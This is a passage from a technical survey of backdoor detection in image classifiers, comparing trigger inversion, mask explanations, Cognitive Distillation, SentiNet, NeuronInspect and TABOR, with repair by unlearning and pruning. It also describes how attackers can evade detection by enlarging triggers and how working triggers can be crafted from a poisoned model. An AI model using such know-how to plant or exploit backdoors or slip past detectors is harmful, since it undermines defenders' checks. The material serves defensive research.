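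The literature on model-wide explanations uses a looser definition than trigger inversion. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set of features a global contrastive reason if altering them can change the prediction for every input. The new values may differ between inputs, whereas a trigger has the same values for every input. Pixel 9 does not qualify in the toy model, because an image with pixels 1 to 4 on stays in class $t$ whatever the value of pixel 9. Trigger inversion avoids this by leaving out images that already belong to the target class.

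*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proved that a global contrastive reason must overlap with every local sufficient reason, so the connection between contrastive and sufficient reasons also holds across the global and local levels. *Why this and not that?* (2025), however, argues that contrastive explanations are inherently local because they compare an actual case with an alternative, and that a global version needs its own definition.

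### What carries over to learned masks

The theorem about single inputs requires preservation and deletion masks to overlap, but it allows the freed pixels to take any value. A learned mask usually has one fill, and the two masks may then not overlap. Suppose pixels 1, 2 and 3 of an image are all on, and a model outputs $t$ exactly when pixel 1 is on and pixels 2 and 3 have the same value. With "off" as the fill, keeping only pixel 1 preserves $t$, because pixels 2 and 3 are then both off. Deleting only pixel 3 destroys $t$, so the preservation mask and the deletion mask have no pixel in common.

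For masks of zeros and ones, the theorem still holds with a single fill if uncovering more of the image never destroys the prediction. This condition is probably often roughly true, since Fong and colleagues' larger masks almost always scored at least as high as their smaller ones, up to the selected area. But they compared only the best mask of each size, and the condition applies to all masks.

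Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 theorem covers changes that make an image lose its class, not changes that move it to a particular class. For a classifier with ten classes, it therefore does not apply to trigger searches that examine pairs of source and target classes, as some do. The 2019 theorem does apply to a trigger that works on every image, because such a trigger guarantees the target class $t$ and conflicts with every set of pixel values that rules out $t$.

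Allowing any value also has a disadvantage for real images. An exact explanation of a 7 must hold for every combination of the remaining pixels, including adversarial patterns, so it may need to contain most of the image. One corner pixel among several hundred would then not look suspicious. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a possible compromise, in which the explanation only has to hold for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. The theorem remains true under this restriction, but the distance would have to be large enough to include the trigger, and the defender does not know how large that is.

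Exact methods use solvers that can prove a set is minimal, which gradient descent cannot do for a mask explanation or a recovered trigger.

### The same adversarial solutions, but not all the same remedies

Both searches reward any pattern that produces the required output, so both can end at an adversarial pattern. Examples are the swirls that Fong and Vedaldi's mask added to a cup, and a small trigger for a class that no backdoor targets. On traffic signs, Guo, Wang and colleagues found that the false triggers recovered by inversion were often scattered or very large, and that some covered the sign itself.

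Trigger inversion gives the search much more freedom than explaining a prediction with an input mask. Fong and Vedaldi's mask has 28 × 28 = 784 adjustable values. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the mask and pattern in Neural Cleanse together have 200,704, or 256 times as many. Optimising over many images offsets some of this extra freedom.

Some remedies suit both searches, such as penalising rough masks and applying small random transformations to the image during the search. A coarse mask is less suitable for finding triggers. Each value in Fong and Vedaldi's mask covers 8 × 8 pixels, which is larger than the entire trigger in three of Wang and colleagues' models, a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 square. A search with such a mask would overestimate the size of these triggers, and Neural Cleanse uses size to detect them.

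The most important difference is whether unnatural images are allowed. Fong and Vedaldi try to avoid them because they want to describe how a network behaves under normal conditions, and Chang and colleagues use a generator to avoid them too. But attackers often choose a trigger because it does not occur in ordinary images. A generator that fills in the dark corner of a digit image will make it dark again, so the white square used as the trigger will never appear. Trigger inversion therefore has to allow unnatural patterns, which also lets in the adversarial patterns that mask explanations are designed to exclude.

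## How to use mask explanations to detect backdoors

Mask explanations are most useful for detecting a backdoor when the image contains the trigger. A defender who has such an image can explain the classifier's prediction on it directly. If only clean images are available, the defender needs a method that can find patterns absent from those images, and usually has to examine every class.

### With a suspicious image: measuring the mask

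Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small mask. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, look for an image with an unusually small mask instead. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for a preservation mask $k$, in which 1 means that the pixel stays:

$$\min_k\; \big\|f(x) - f\big(kx + (1-k)\,\delta\big)\big\|_1 + \alpha\,|k| + \beta\,TV(k)$$

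Here $f$ gives either the scores of all the classes before the model converts them into probabilities, or the features in the last layer before the scores. The first term adds up the differences between the outputs for the original and the masked image, $|k|$ is the mask norm, and $TV$ is total variation. The search preserves the whole output rather than the probability of one class, so the user doesn't have to name a class, and the computation per image doesn't depend on the number of classes.

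The fill $\delta$ is a single random colour, which the search draws afresh at each of its 100 steps. With a black fill, the search can remove black pixels without changing the image, even if the model relies on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues saw this happen with a black-and-white trigger, where the mask kept only the white pixels. With the random fill, removing a black pixel almost always changes the image, and the mask showed the black pixels too.

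To decide whether an image carries a trigger, the defender computes masks for some clean images and takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their mask norms. An image is suspicious if its own mask norm is at most

$$t = \mu - \gamma\sigma$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strict the test is. If clean images have a mean mask norm of 300 and a standard deviation of 60, the threshold is 240 for $\gamma = 1$ and 180 for $\gamma = 2$. Someone checking a training set for stamped images may have no images known to be clean, and can look for unusually low values among all the training images instead.

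### Small masks for large triggers

A small mask is expected when the trigger is a small patch. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that masks were also small for eight attacks that change the whole image, for example by blending in a picture, applying a photo filter or warping it. They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained with triggers on 5 per cent of the images. The masks were faint, scattered pixels, often away from the main object, while clean images in the backdoored models gave large masks that roughly followed the object.

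The models had apparently learned to respond to only part of each trigger. To check this, Huang, Ma and colleagues kept the trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05, restored the original pixels everywhere else, and trained new models on the resulting images. This reduced the eight image-wide triggers to about 40 per cent of the image. The attack success rate hardly fell, and for three attacks it rose slightly.

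But they measured that success rate with the full triggers. The experiment therefore shows that 40 per cent of a trigger is enough to teach a model the backdoor, but doesn't directly test whether 40 per cent is enough to activate it. Also, 40 per cent of an image is not a small area. The mask norm is low because many of the values in that area are low.

Cognitive Distillation detected almost every trigger well. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five network architectures. The AUC here measures how well a method separates images with the trigger from clean ones. STRIP blends the suspicious image with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The frequency detector is a separate classifier that looks for unusual fine detail in the image.

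| Trigger | STRIP | Frequency detector | Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Patch (Trojan Attack) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| A few pixels, different for each image | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Patch with adversarial noise | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Optimised noise | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Blended picture | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Periodic signal | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
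| Photo filter | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Style transfer | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Smooth pattern | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Warping | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The average was 0.95 when tests on traffic signs and ImageNet were included, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. STRIP is slightly better for a plain patch, which survives blending, but it is close to guessing for filters and smooth patterns because they don't survive blending.

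Results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. For the plain patch, Cognitive Distillation had an AUC of 1.00 on two architectures but only 0.78 on the deepest, which has 101 layers.

Even when the AUC is high, most alarms can be false if few of the images carry a trigger. The same problem arises when screening models for rare backdoors. With $\gamma = 1$, the method flagged 11 to 17 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images in the tests of most attacks. This is about what one should expect, since 16 per cent of normally distributed values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. A larger $\gamma$ gives fewer false alarms but misses more triggers.

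An attacker can avoid detection by making the model rely on more of the image. When Huang, Ma and colleagues enlarged the patch, the method failed only when the patch was about as large as the main object. They also changed the training to make the model respond evenly to all the pixels of a stamped image. The AUC stayed above 0.8 for patches and blended pictures. For filters and similar triggers, the masks grew, but the attack success rate fell to 40 per cent or less.

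### Small masks without an attacker

A small mask shows that the model relies on little of the image, whatever the reason. Huang, Ma and colleagues made use of this to look for biases in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for 40 attributes, such as hair colour. They trained a classifier for each attribute and selected the 0.5 per cent of images with the smallest masks. They then compared how common the other attributes were among the selected images and in the whole collection. If a share $p$ of all images has some attribute and a share $q$ of the selected ones does, the bias score is

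$$s = \frac{q - p}{\max(p,\, 1-p)}$$

For example, if 15 per cent of all faces have blond hair but 95 per cent of the selected ones do, the score is 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94. For the gender classifier, the strongest attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup, which matches a bias other researchers had found in CelebA. Brown and black hair had negative scores, so they were rarer among the images with the smallest masks than in the full set.

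Nobody planted these shortcuts, so they are related to natural triggers. The method cannot tell them apart from a backdoor, so someone looking for an attacker has to examine the flagged images further. Huang, Ma and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even in a dataset that no one has tampered with.

### With a suspicious image: trying the region elsewhere

One way to examine them is to cut out the decisive region and try it on other images. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on this test. It finds the region with a saliency map instead of an optimised mask, which takes far less computation:

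1. Run Grad-CAM for the predicted class and keep every pixel whose value is at least 15 per cent of the maximum.
2. Cut the image into segments, classify each one, and take the two most confident predictions of other classes. Run Grad-CAM for those classes too, and subtract their regions from the first to get further candidate regions.
3. Paste each candidate region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them the model now assigns to the suspicious image's class.
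4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that onto the clean images, and record the model's average confidence.

Step 2 is there because a heatmap can cover more than the trigger. In a face recognition model, the heatmap covered both the trigger in the corner and the person's face. The face also supports other classes, so subtracting the regions that support those classes leaves the trigger.

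The noise in step 4 is a control, because a large region will change many predictions simply by hiding whatever was in the photograph. Suppose two regions each change 90 of the 100 predictions. If noise in the first region leaves the model 95 per cent confident on average, the region hides little, and its content must be responsible for the changes. If noise in the second region reduces the confidence to 30 per cent, hiding the object could explain most of the changes. Chou and colleagues plot the two measurements for clean images, fit a curve along the edge of the points, and treat an image that falls too far outside the curve as an attack. This method doesn't need any examples of attacks.

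Trigger inversion relies on the rule that a backdoored classifier assigns any image with the trigger patch to one class. Steps 3 and 4 test this rule with a patch that is already known, so they don't need to search for one. The share of images whose predicted class changes is an estimate of the attack success rate.

| Model and attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Trojan Attack trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
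| Road signs, backdoor with a yellow flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed adversarial patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a coarse heatmap. The layer Grad-CAM used in that model has only 12 × 12 cells, so the region probably included parts of the sign as well as the flower. An optimised mask could outline the trigger more closely but would take more computation.

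The last two models have no backdoor. SentiNet detects adversarial patches as well as triggers, and the defender can't tell from an alarm alone which of the two it has found. This matters mainly when the defender has to decide whether to keep the model, rather than just whether to reject the image.

SentiNet also assumes that the trigger is compact and works on many images. If the trigger is a warp or a pattern made for one image, SentiNet has no useful region to cut out. When both assumptions hold, an attacker designing a patch for a finished model has trouble hiding it. Chou and colleagues could shift the heatmap at will by changing the whole image, but changes confined to a patch affected the heatmap only near the patch. When they altered the patch to make the heatmap fainter, the patch's success rate also fell.

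### With only clean images: comparing heatmaps

Both of these methods work only after somebody has used the trigger. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, object that this is too late, and try to find the target class from clean images alone. They compute a heatmap of each image for every class, not only the one the model predicts. In a backdoored traffic sign model, the heatmaps for the target class looked different from the others.

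NeuronInspect's heatmaps can reveal a backdoor on a clean image, which no mask explanation could do in the nine-pixel example. Instead of removing pixels, NeuronInspect computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to them, which also shows how the score would change if a dark pixel became brighter. If brightening the corner would raise the score of class 20, the corner can stand out in the heatmap even when the trigger is absent. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava use the scores before the model converts them into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also drop negative gradients during backpropagation, so that the heatmap shows only evidence for the class.

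But a gradient describes only very small changes, and a backdoor may not respond to those. Many units in a network output zero until their input passes a threshold, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back. For example, suppose a unit adds up the 16 corner pixels that a white square would cover, subtracts 10, and outputs zero if the result is negative. On a clean image with a black corner, the sum is 0, so making one pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the unit's output. If the backdoor depended on this unit alone, the heatmap would be blank in the corner. The method therefore works only if the backdoor already responds a little to clean images.

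Trigger inversion has less trouble with this because it starts from a random pattern, which may partly activate such a unit, and recomputes the gradient after every step. NeuronInspect in effect uses only the first step from a clean image, which makes it fast but easier to mislead.

The method summarises the heatmaps of each class with three measurements:

- **Size.** The sum of the heatmap's values, as in the mask norm.
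- **Roughness.** How much each pixel differs from its neighbours, added up over the heatmap, much as in total variation.
- **Change between images.** The heatmaps are cut to zeros and ones and compared across images. A trigger that works on every image should make the same place stand out each time.

For two images, the last measurement counts the pixels that stand out in only one heatmap. For more images, the printed formula counts the pixels that stand out in an odd number of heatmaps, so three identical heatmaps would not score zero. The method takes a weighted sum of the three measurements, then looks for a class with an unusually low total, using a version of the anomaly index with the same threshold of 2.

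Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava compared it with Neural Cleanse on traffic sign models, using two trigger designs, two corners and five sizes. These are the anomaly indices for one design in the bottom right corner:

| Trigger size | Neural Cleanse | NeuronInspect |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger (clean model) | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| 6 × 6 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.97 | 4.03 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.73 | 3.88 |
| 12 × 12 | 2.44 | 3.69 |
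| 14 × 14 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged the target class in 13, including all 12 with triggers of up to 10 × 10 pixels. It has trouble with the largest triggers because it relies on the trigger being small, and a 14 × 14 patch covers 19 per cent of a 32 × 32 image. NeuronInspect also narrowly detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image (index 2.24), which Neural Cleanse missed (index 1.44).

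NeuronInspect was about ten times faster than Neural Cleanse, taking 54 seconds instead of 557 for the 43 traffic sign classes and 4 seconds instead of 44 for the ten MNIST digits.

The results tables include only two clean models, one for traffic signs and one for MNIST, which is too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. The clean MNIST model's index was 1.77, not far below the threshold. The result also depends on how the three measurements are weighted. In one traffic sign model, neither size nor roughness by itself flagged any class, and the change between images flagged two clean classes along with the target. Only the combination of all three flagged just the target. The weights differ between the two datasets, and a defender with an unfamiliar model has no known backdoor to tune them on.

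### With other models for comparison

A defender who has many similar models, each known to be clean or backdoored, can use their explanations to learn to recognize a backdoored model. Reese and colleagues describe such a detector, which a team at Boston University developed for TrojAI. It computes attribution maps for the known models, trains a second classifier on the maps to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and then applies that classifier to new models. In the TrojAI round on malware detectors for PDF files, it had an AUC of up to 0.99.

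The simplest of these maps multiplies each input value by its gradient. This can hide a trigger that NeuronInspect might find. If a black pixel has the value 0, the product is 0 no matter how strongly the model would react to a white pixel there.

The other version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$(x - x')\int_0^1 \nabla \ell\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\, da$$

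Here $\ell$ is the loss for the class in question, and $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the black corner again gets the value 0, since $x - x'$ is 0 there. With a white baseline, the path starts from an all-white image, which contains the white square, so the average could reflect the model's response to it. The choice of baseline may therefore determine whether the trigger shows up. Reese and colleagues name this dependence as one of the method's two main limits. The other is that the method may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually don't produce a clear anomaly in the map.

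A team at SRI International applied the same idea to agents that learn to navigate a simple world containing lava. For situations without a trigger, they computed gradients, which measure how small changes in what the agent sees would affect its choice of action and its estimate of how well it is doing. In one example, seeing lava made a clean agent less inclined to move forward, but did not have this effect on a backdoored one. A classifier trained on these gradients to detect backdoored agents had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new set of environments without further tuning. The backdoor changed the agent's normal behaviour in a way that explanations of clean inputs could reveal. In the image classifiers of the earlier sections, the backdoor has little effect on clean images, so explanations of those images may reveal less.

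### An explanation inside trigger inversion

Guo, Wang and colleagues designed TABOR for the usual defender, who has neither a suspicious image nor a collection of other models. It keeps the Neural Cleanse search but uses ideas from mask explanations to rule out bad solutions. The researchers first ran the original search on two traffic sign models, one clean and one backdoored. Some of the triggers it found were scattered, too large or on top of the sign. Others included the planted trigger but surrounded it with unnecessary pixels, so the search identified the right target class but gave a misleading picture of the trigger.

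TABOR adds a penalty for each of these four faults. With $m$ for the mask, $\Delta$ for the pattern, $y$ for the true class of a clean image $x$ and $y_t$ for the candidate class, the penalties are:

1. **Size:** $\lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E\big((1-m)\Delta\big)$, where $E$ is the L1 norm plus the L2 norm. The second part removes colours that the pattern has outside the mask.
2. **Scatter:** $\lambda_3 s(m) + \lambda_4 s\big((1-m)\Delta\big)$, where $s$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values.
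3. **Blocking:** $\lambda_5\, \ell\big(y, f((1-m)x)\big)$. With the masked region blacked out, the model should still recognise the clean image.
4. **Unnecessary pixels:** $\lambda_6\, \ell\big(y_t, f(m\Delta)\big)$. The trigger alone, on a black background, should produce the candidate class.

The third penalty reverses the objective of a deletion mask, which is to destroy the prediction. Deleting the area under a trigger's mask should leave the prediction intact, because a patch in the corner doesn't cover the sign.

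The fourth penalty comes from a preservation mask. Guo, Wang and colleagues first considered a separate explanation step. One would stamp the recovered trigger on many images, find the smallest region of each that sustains the new prediction, and keep the pixels that most of these regions share. That would require a search for every image, so they built the explanation into the objective. Let $k$ be a preservation mask with a black fill for the stamped image. It should make the following loss small:

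$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(k\,[(1-m)x + m\Delta])\big) = \ell\big(y_t,\, f(k(1-m)\,x + km\,\Delta)\big)$$

If the trigger really is what decides the prediction, the explanation should be the trigger itself, so they set $k = m$. For a mask of zeros and ones, $m(1-m)$ is 0 at every pixel and $m \times m$ is $m$. The clean image drops out of the formula and leaves

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(m\Delta)\big)$$

The short formula takes much less compute because it uses one image per step and no second mask. It is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. Where the mask value is 0.5, the full formula gives $0.25x + 0.25\Delta$ and the short one gives $0.5\Delta$, so the two differ until the mask values reach zero or one.

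The fourth penalty also can't remove unnecessary pixels by itself, because a trigger with a ring of extra pixels around it may well still produce the target class on a black background. This penalty favors triggers that are enough to produce the target class, and the size penalty has to make them small. The two terms of a preservation mask have the same roles.

After the search, TABOR scores the triggers with a new measure that replaces the mask norm in the outlier test:

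$$A = \log(\text{area}) + \log(\text{roughness}) - \log a_1 - \log a_2 - \log a_3$$

Here $a_1$ is the attack success rate, $a_2$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly after the masked region is removed, and $a_3$ is the success rate of the trigger on its own. A low score is suspicious. The score uses logarithms, so halving any of the three rates raises it as much as doubling the area does. A small trigger that blocks the sign therefore gets a higher score and no longer looks planted.

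### How closely TABOR recovers the trigger

Guo, Wang and colleagues tested TABOR on 20 backdoored models for traffic signs and 20 for ImageNet, plus one clean model for each dataset. The triggers were plain squares or the Firefox logo, in several sizes and placed in different corners of the image. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the mask covers. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table gives averages calculated from the individual models' results.

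| | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs: precision | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Traffic signs: recall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Traffic signs: F1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet: precision | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet: recall | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet: F1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

(For three ImageNet models, the trigger from Neural Cleanse missed the planted one completely. These count as an F1 of 0. One printed F1 score doesn't match its precision and recall, so the average uses a corrected value.)

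On traffic signs, the main gain is in precision, as nearly everything TABOR marks belongs to the planted trigger, though it often marks only half of the trigger. Low recall isn't necessarily a failure of the search, since part of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. How well TABOR recovers a trigger also depends heavily on the trigger's shape. On ImageNet, its average F1 was 0.64 for squares but only 0.21 for the logo, so a person looking at the recovered trigger would often not recognise the logo.

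They report that TABOR correctly determined whether each model had a backdoor, though it usually flagged some clean classes too. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, and it also flagged the clean traffic sign model. Those misses are hard to reconcile with the NeuronInspect experiments, where Neural Cleanse found the target class for every trigger of up to 10 × 10 pixels. Both groups used the same traffic sign dataset, planted the backdoors by poisoning the training data, and put triggers of the same sizes in the corners. The results for Neural Cleanse evidently depend on how one trains the models and runs the search, and each group was comparing it with its own method, so the size of TABOR's advantage is uncertain.

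When a model had two triggers for the same class, each method found only one. After Guo, Wang and colleagues repaired the model and searched again, TABOR found the second trigger in the traffic sign model but not in the ImageNet model. A defender who repairs a model should therefore scan it again, though the repeat scan can still miss a trigger.

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava criticise TABOR for having too many settings, because its penalties need six weights. TABOR adjusts these weights automatically, much as Neural Cleanse does with its single weight. Guo, Wang and colleagues tried every combination of two starting values for each weight and found that the recovered triggers hardly changed. This answers part of the criticism, at least for the one traffic sign model they tested.

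A more serious limit is that TABOR assumes the trigger is a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner of the image, on the grounds that attackers prefer simple, reliable triggers and that a trigger in the middle might hide what people need to see. But Gu and colleagues stuck their Post-it note on the stop sign itself, and the TrojAI organisers also placed triggers on signs. The blocking penalty does no harm if the model still recognises the sign with that part blacked out, but if the trigger covers the number on a speed-limit sign, the penalty pushes the search away from the real trigger. TABOR is also unsuitable for warps and filters, for the same reasons as Neural Cleanse.

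### Which method to use, and what it costs

| What the defender has | Suitable method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious image, probably with a patch | SentiNet | About 2.5 seconds per image | Misses triggers that are spread out or made for one image |
| A suspicious image, unknown kind of trigger | Cognitive Distillation | 100 optimisation steps per image | Many false alarms unless the threshold is strict |
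| Clean images and little time | NeuronInspect | Under a tenth of the time of Neural Cleanse | The backdoor may not show in the gradient |
| Clean images, and a need to see the trigger | TABOR | A full search for every class | Assumes a simple shape in a corner |
| Many similar models with known labels | Attribution maps and a trained classifier | Collecting or training the models | May not carry over to other kinds of model |

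For a model already in service, the time per image matters most. SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds, 2 of which are spent segmenting the image. That is acceptable at a door with face recognition but not in a moving car. Reese and colleagues suggest a fast filter that rejects suspicious inputs immediately, followed by a slower and more accurate method that examines them offline. Cognitive Distillation could serve as the slower method. Pasting the region it finds onto clean images, as SentiNet does, would then show whether that region also determines the model's predictions on those images. This should remove some of the false alarms, but not those caused by natural triggers.

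A single confirmed image also gives the defender the target class and, if the trigger is a patch, most of the pattern. Trigger inversion can then examine only that class instead of all of them.

Checking a training set with Cognitive Distillation can take more passes through the network than training the model. The search runs each image through the network 100 times, whereas Huang, Ma and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models in 60 passes over the data. The check may still be worthwhile if the defender wants to repair the model, because mask size can be used to choose the images for the repair. Huang, Ma and colleagues took the 2.5 per cent of images with the smallest masks as probably stamped and the 70 per cent with the largest as probably clean. They then trained the model to unlearn the first group while keeping its accuracy on the second. This lowered the attack success rate more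 than the same repair did with its original method of choosing images.

Before a model is deployed, the defender usually has only clean images. NeuronInspect can then rank the classes by suspicion within about a minute, and trigger inversion can start with the most suspicious. TABOR is the better choice for inversion if the trigger is likely to be a sticker in a corner and a person will have to judge the result. Each of its optimization steps runs the model on the blacked-out images as well as the stamped ones, so it should take roughly twice as long as a step of Neural Cleanse. If NeuronInspect finds nothing, inversion still has to be run on every class, because a backdoor that doesn't respond to small changes in the input won't show up in the heatmaps.

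## How to test whether a recovered trigger or a mask is right

Trigger inversion always returns a pattern, and an attribution method always highlights something, so the result needs checking. Whether it is right depends partly on its purpose. A guard looking for a sticker in camera footage needs the attacker's own pattern, whereas an engineer repairing the model only needs a pattern that works through the same parts of the network. Researchers can check both by planting a backdoor themselves, so they know the right answer. A defender with a real model can run only some of these checks.

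### Comparing the recovered trigger with the attacker's

The easiest check is to stamp the recovered trigger on images that the search did not use. When Wang and colleagues ran their search on test images, they used half for the search and the other half to measure success. Tao and colleagues' kangaroo trigger failed this kind of check. Passing does not prove there is a backdoor, because triggers for clean classes may pass too.

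Anyone who knows the planted trigger can also measure how closely the recovered trigger matches it. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. A recovered trigger that covers 12 of the white square's 16 pixels and nothing else scores 12/16, or 0.75. With four more pixels outside the square, it scores 12/20, or 0.6. The precision and recall of TABOR's triggers express the same comparison in two numbers. A score near 0 may mean that the search failed, but the recovered triggers in the two Trojan Attack models lay in the wrong part of the image and still worked almost every time.

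Wang and colleagues therefore compared how the two triggers affect neurons inside the network. They ranked the neurons in the second to last layer by how much more active they are on stamped images than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1 per cent of neurons in that layer to zero. The table gives the average activation of the top neurons on 1,000 images. The last column compares the top 1 per cent for the recovered trigger with those for the attacker's, again as intersection over union.

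| Model | Clean images | With recovered trigger | With attacker's trigger | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.12 |

In all six models, the recovered trigger makes these neurons at least three times as active as clean images do. Wang and colleagues conclude that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons. The last column supports this for the models with a white square, but much less for the Trojan Attack models, where the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger are mostly different ones. The figure for YouTube Face is rough because 1 per cent of that layer's 160 neurons is only one or two neurons.

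They also built a filter that rejects any image on which the recovered trigger's top neurons are unusually active. They set it to reject 5 per cent of clean images, then tested it on images containing the attacker's trigger. It missed fewer than 2 per cent of these in each of the four white-square models, but 4.3 and 28.5 per cent in the Trojan Attack models. The more the neurons activated by the two triggers differ, the less a defender can rely on the recovered trigger in place of the real one.

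### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

If the recovered trigger and the attacker's trigger work through the same mechanism, training the model to ignore one should disable the other. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a procedure called unlearning. They took 10 per cent of the training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass. They then measured the success rate of the attacker's trigger, which the model had not seen during unlearning. For comparison, they repeated the procedure once with the attacker's trigger and once with only clean images.

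| Model | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Attacker's trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

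Unlearning with the recovered trigger worked almost as well as with the attacker's own, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the first four models, more training on clean images alone (last column) left the backdoor nearly intact, so the recovered trigger must have made the difference. In the Trojan Attack models, the same training removed most or all of the backdoor, so successful unlearning there is hardly evidence that the search found the right trigger.

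Pruning, another repair, revealed a mismatch between the recovered trigger and the attacker's in one of these models. Wang and colleagues set neurons to zero, starting with those that respond most to the recovered trigger. In the traffic sign model, removing about 30 per cent of the neurons in the layer brought the success rate of both triggers close to zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In Trojan Square, removing 30 per cent cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3 per cent of images. A defender who tested the repaired model only with the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that it was nearly safe.

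The same can happen when a model has several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, but a single search recovered only one. Three rounds of searching and unlearning reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5 per cent. Unlike Wang and colleagues, a defender would not know when to stop. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep weaknesses that nobody has found.

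### Working triggers that the attacker never used

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, deliberately made working triggers that look nothing like the attacker's. They wanted to know whether someone with the backdoored model, but without the trigger or the training data, could also control it.

Their method needs a person to look at pictures:

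1. Put a denoising network in front of the classifier, add random noise to many copies of the image, and take the most frequent prediction. The combined classifier reacts less to tiny changes in the input.
2. Make adversarial examples for this combined classifier, allowing changes large enough to see.
3. Look for patches of dense, unusual colour in the results.
4. Cut out such a patch, or fill a square of 30 × 30 pixels with its colour, and use it as a trigger on the original classifier.

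The first step matters because adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier look like noise to people. Adversarial examples for a classifier that resists small changes to its input tend to show recognisable features of another class, and if that classifier is backdoored, they show colours related to the trigger.

Sun and colleagues tried this on six ImageNet classifiers, three with two classes and three with five, using three ways of poisoning the training data. The new triggers worked better than the attacker's in all six. In one five-class model, the attacker's trigger, a square of random colours, worked on 72.6 per cent of images and a new one worked on 89.2 per cent. Patches cut at random from the same adversarial examples worked on only 8 to 20 per cent. The 89.2 per cent is the best of several attempts, which slightly favours the new triggers, but other attempts also worked better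 than the original. When the attacker's trigger was a black and white pattern chosen to blend in with photographs of pandas, it worked on 75.8 per cent of images, while two noisy patches that looked completely different worked on 88.6 and 83.0 per cent.

They conclude that a backdoor is never secret, since anyone who has the model can find a way to use it. Poisoning with one pattern teaches the model to respond to many patterns, and you can't tell from a recovered trigger's success rate whether it is the one the attacker used. If it works better than the original, that is, if anything, evidence that the search has found a different trigger.

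To test whether the new patches were simply adversarial patches, which also work on clean models, Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers. The resulting patches caused few errors. In a small study, patches that volunteers made this way had a success rate of 97 per cent on backdoored models and 6 per cent on clean ones. This difference is much clearer than the one Neural Cleanse gives, probably because nobody optimised these patches directly for success across many images, so a high success rate was not guaranteed.

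The study also tested whether people could recognise a backdoored model. Fifteen volunteers who knew some machine learning, but were not familiar with backdoors, saw ten labelled examples and then judged 50 TrojAI classifiers. The five who used the full method were right 89 per cent of the time. Another five used adversarial examples of the original classifier, without the denoiser, and were right 68 per cent of the time. The last five used saliency maps of clean images and were right 52 per cent of the time. Five people per group is very few, but the low score for saliency maps is to be expected, since clean images do not contain the trigger.

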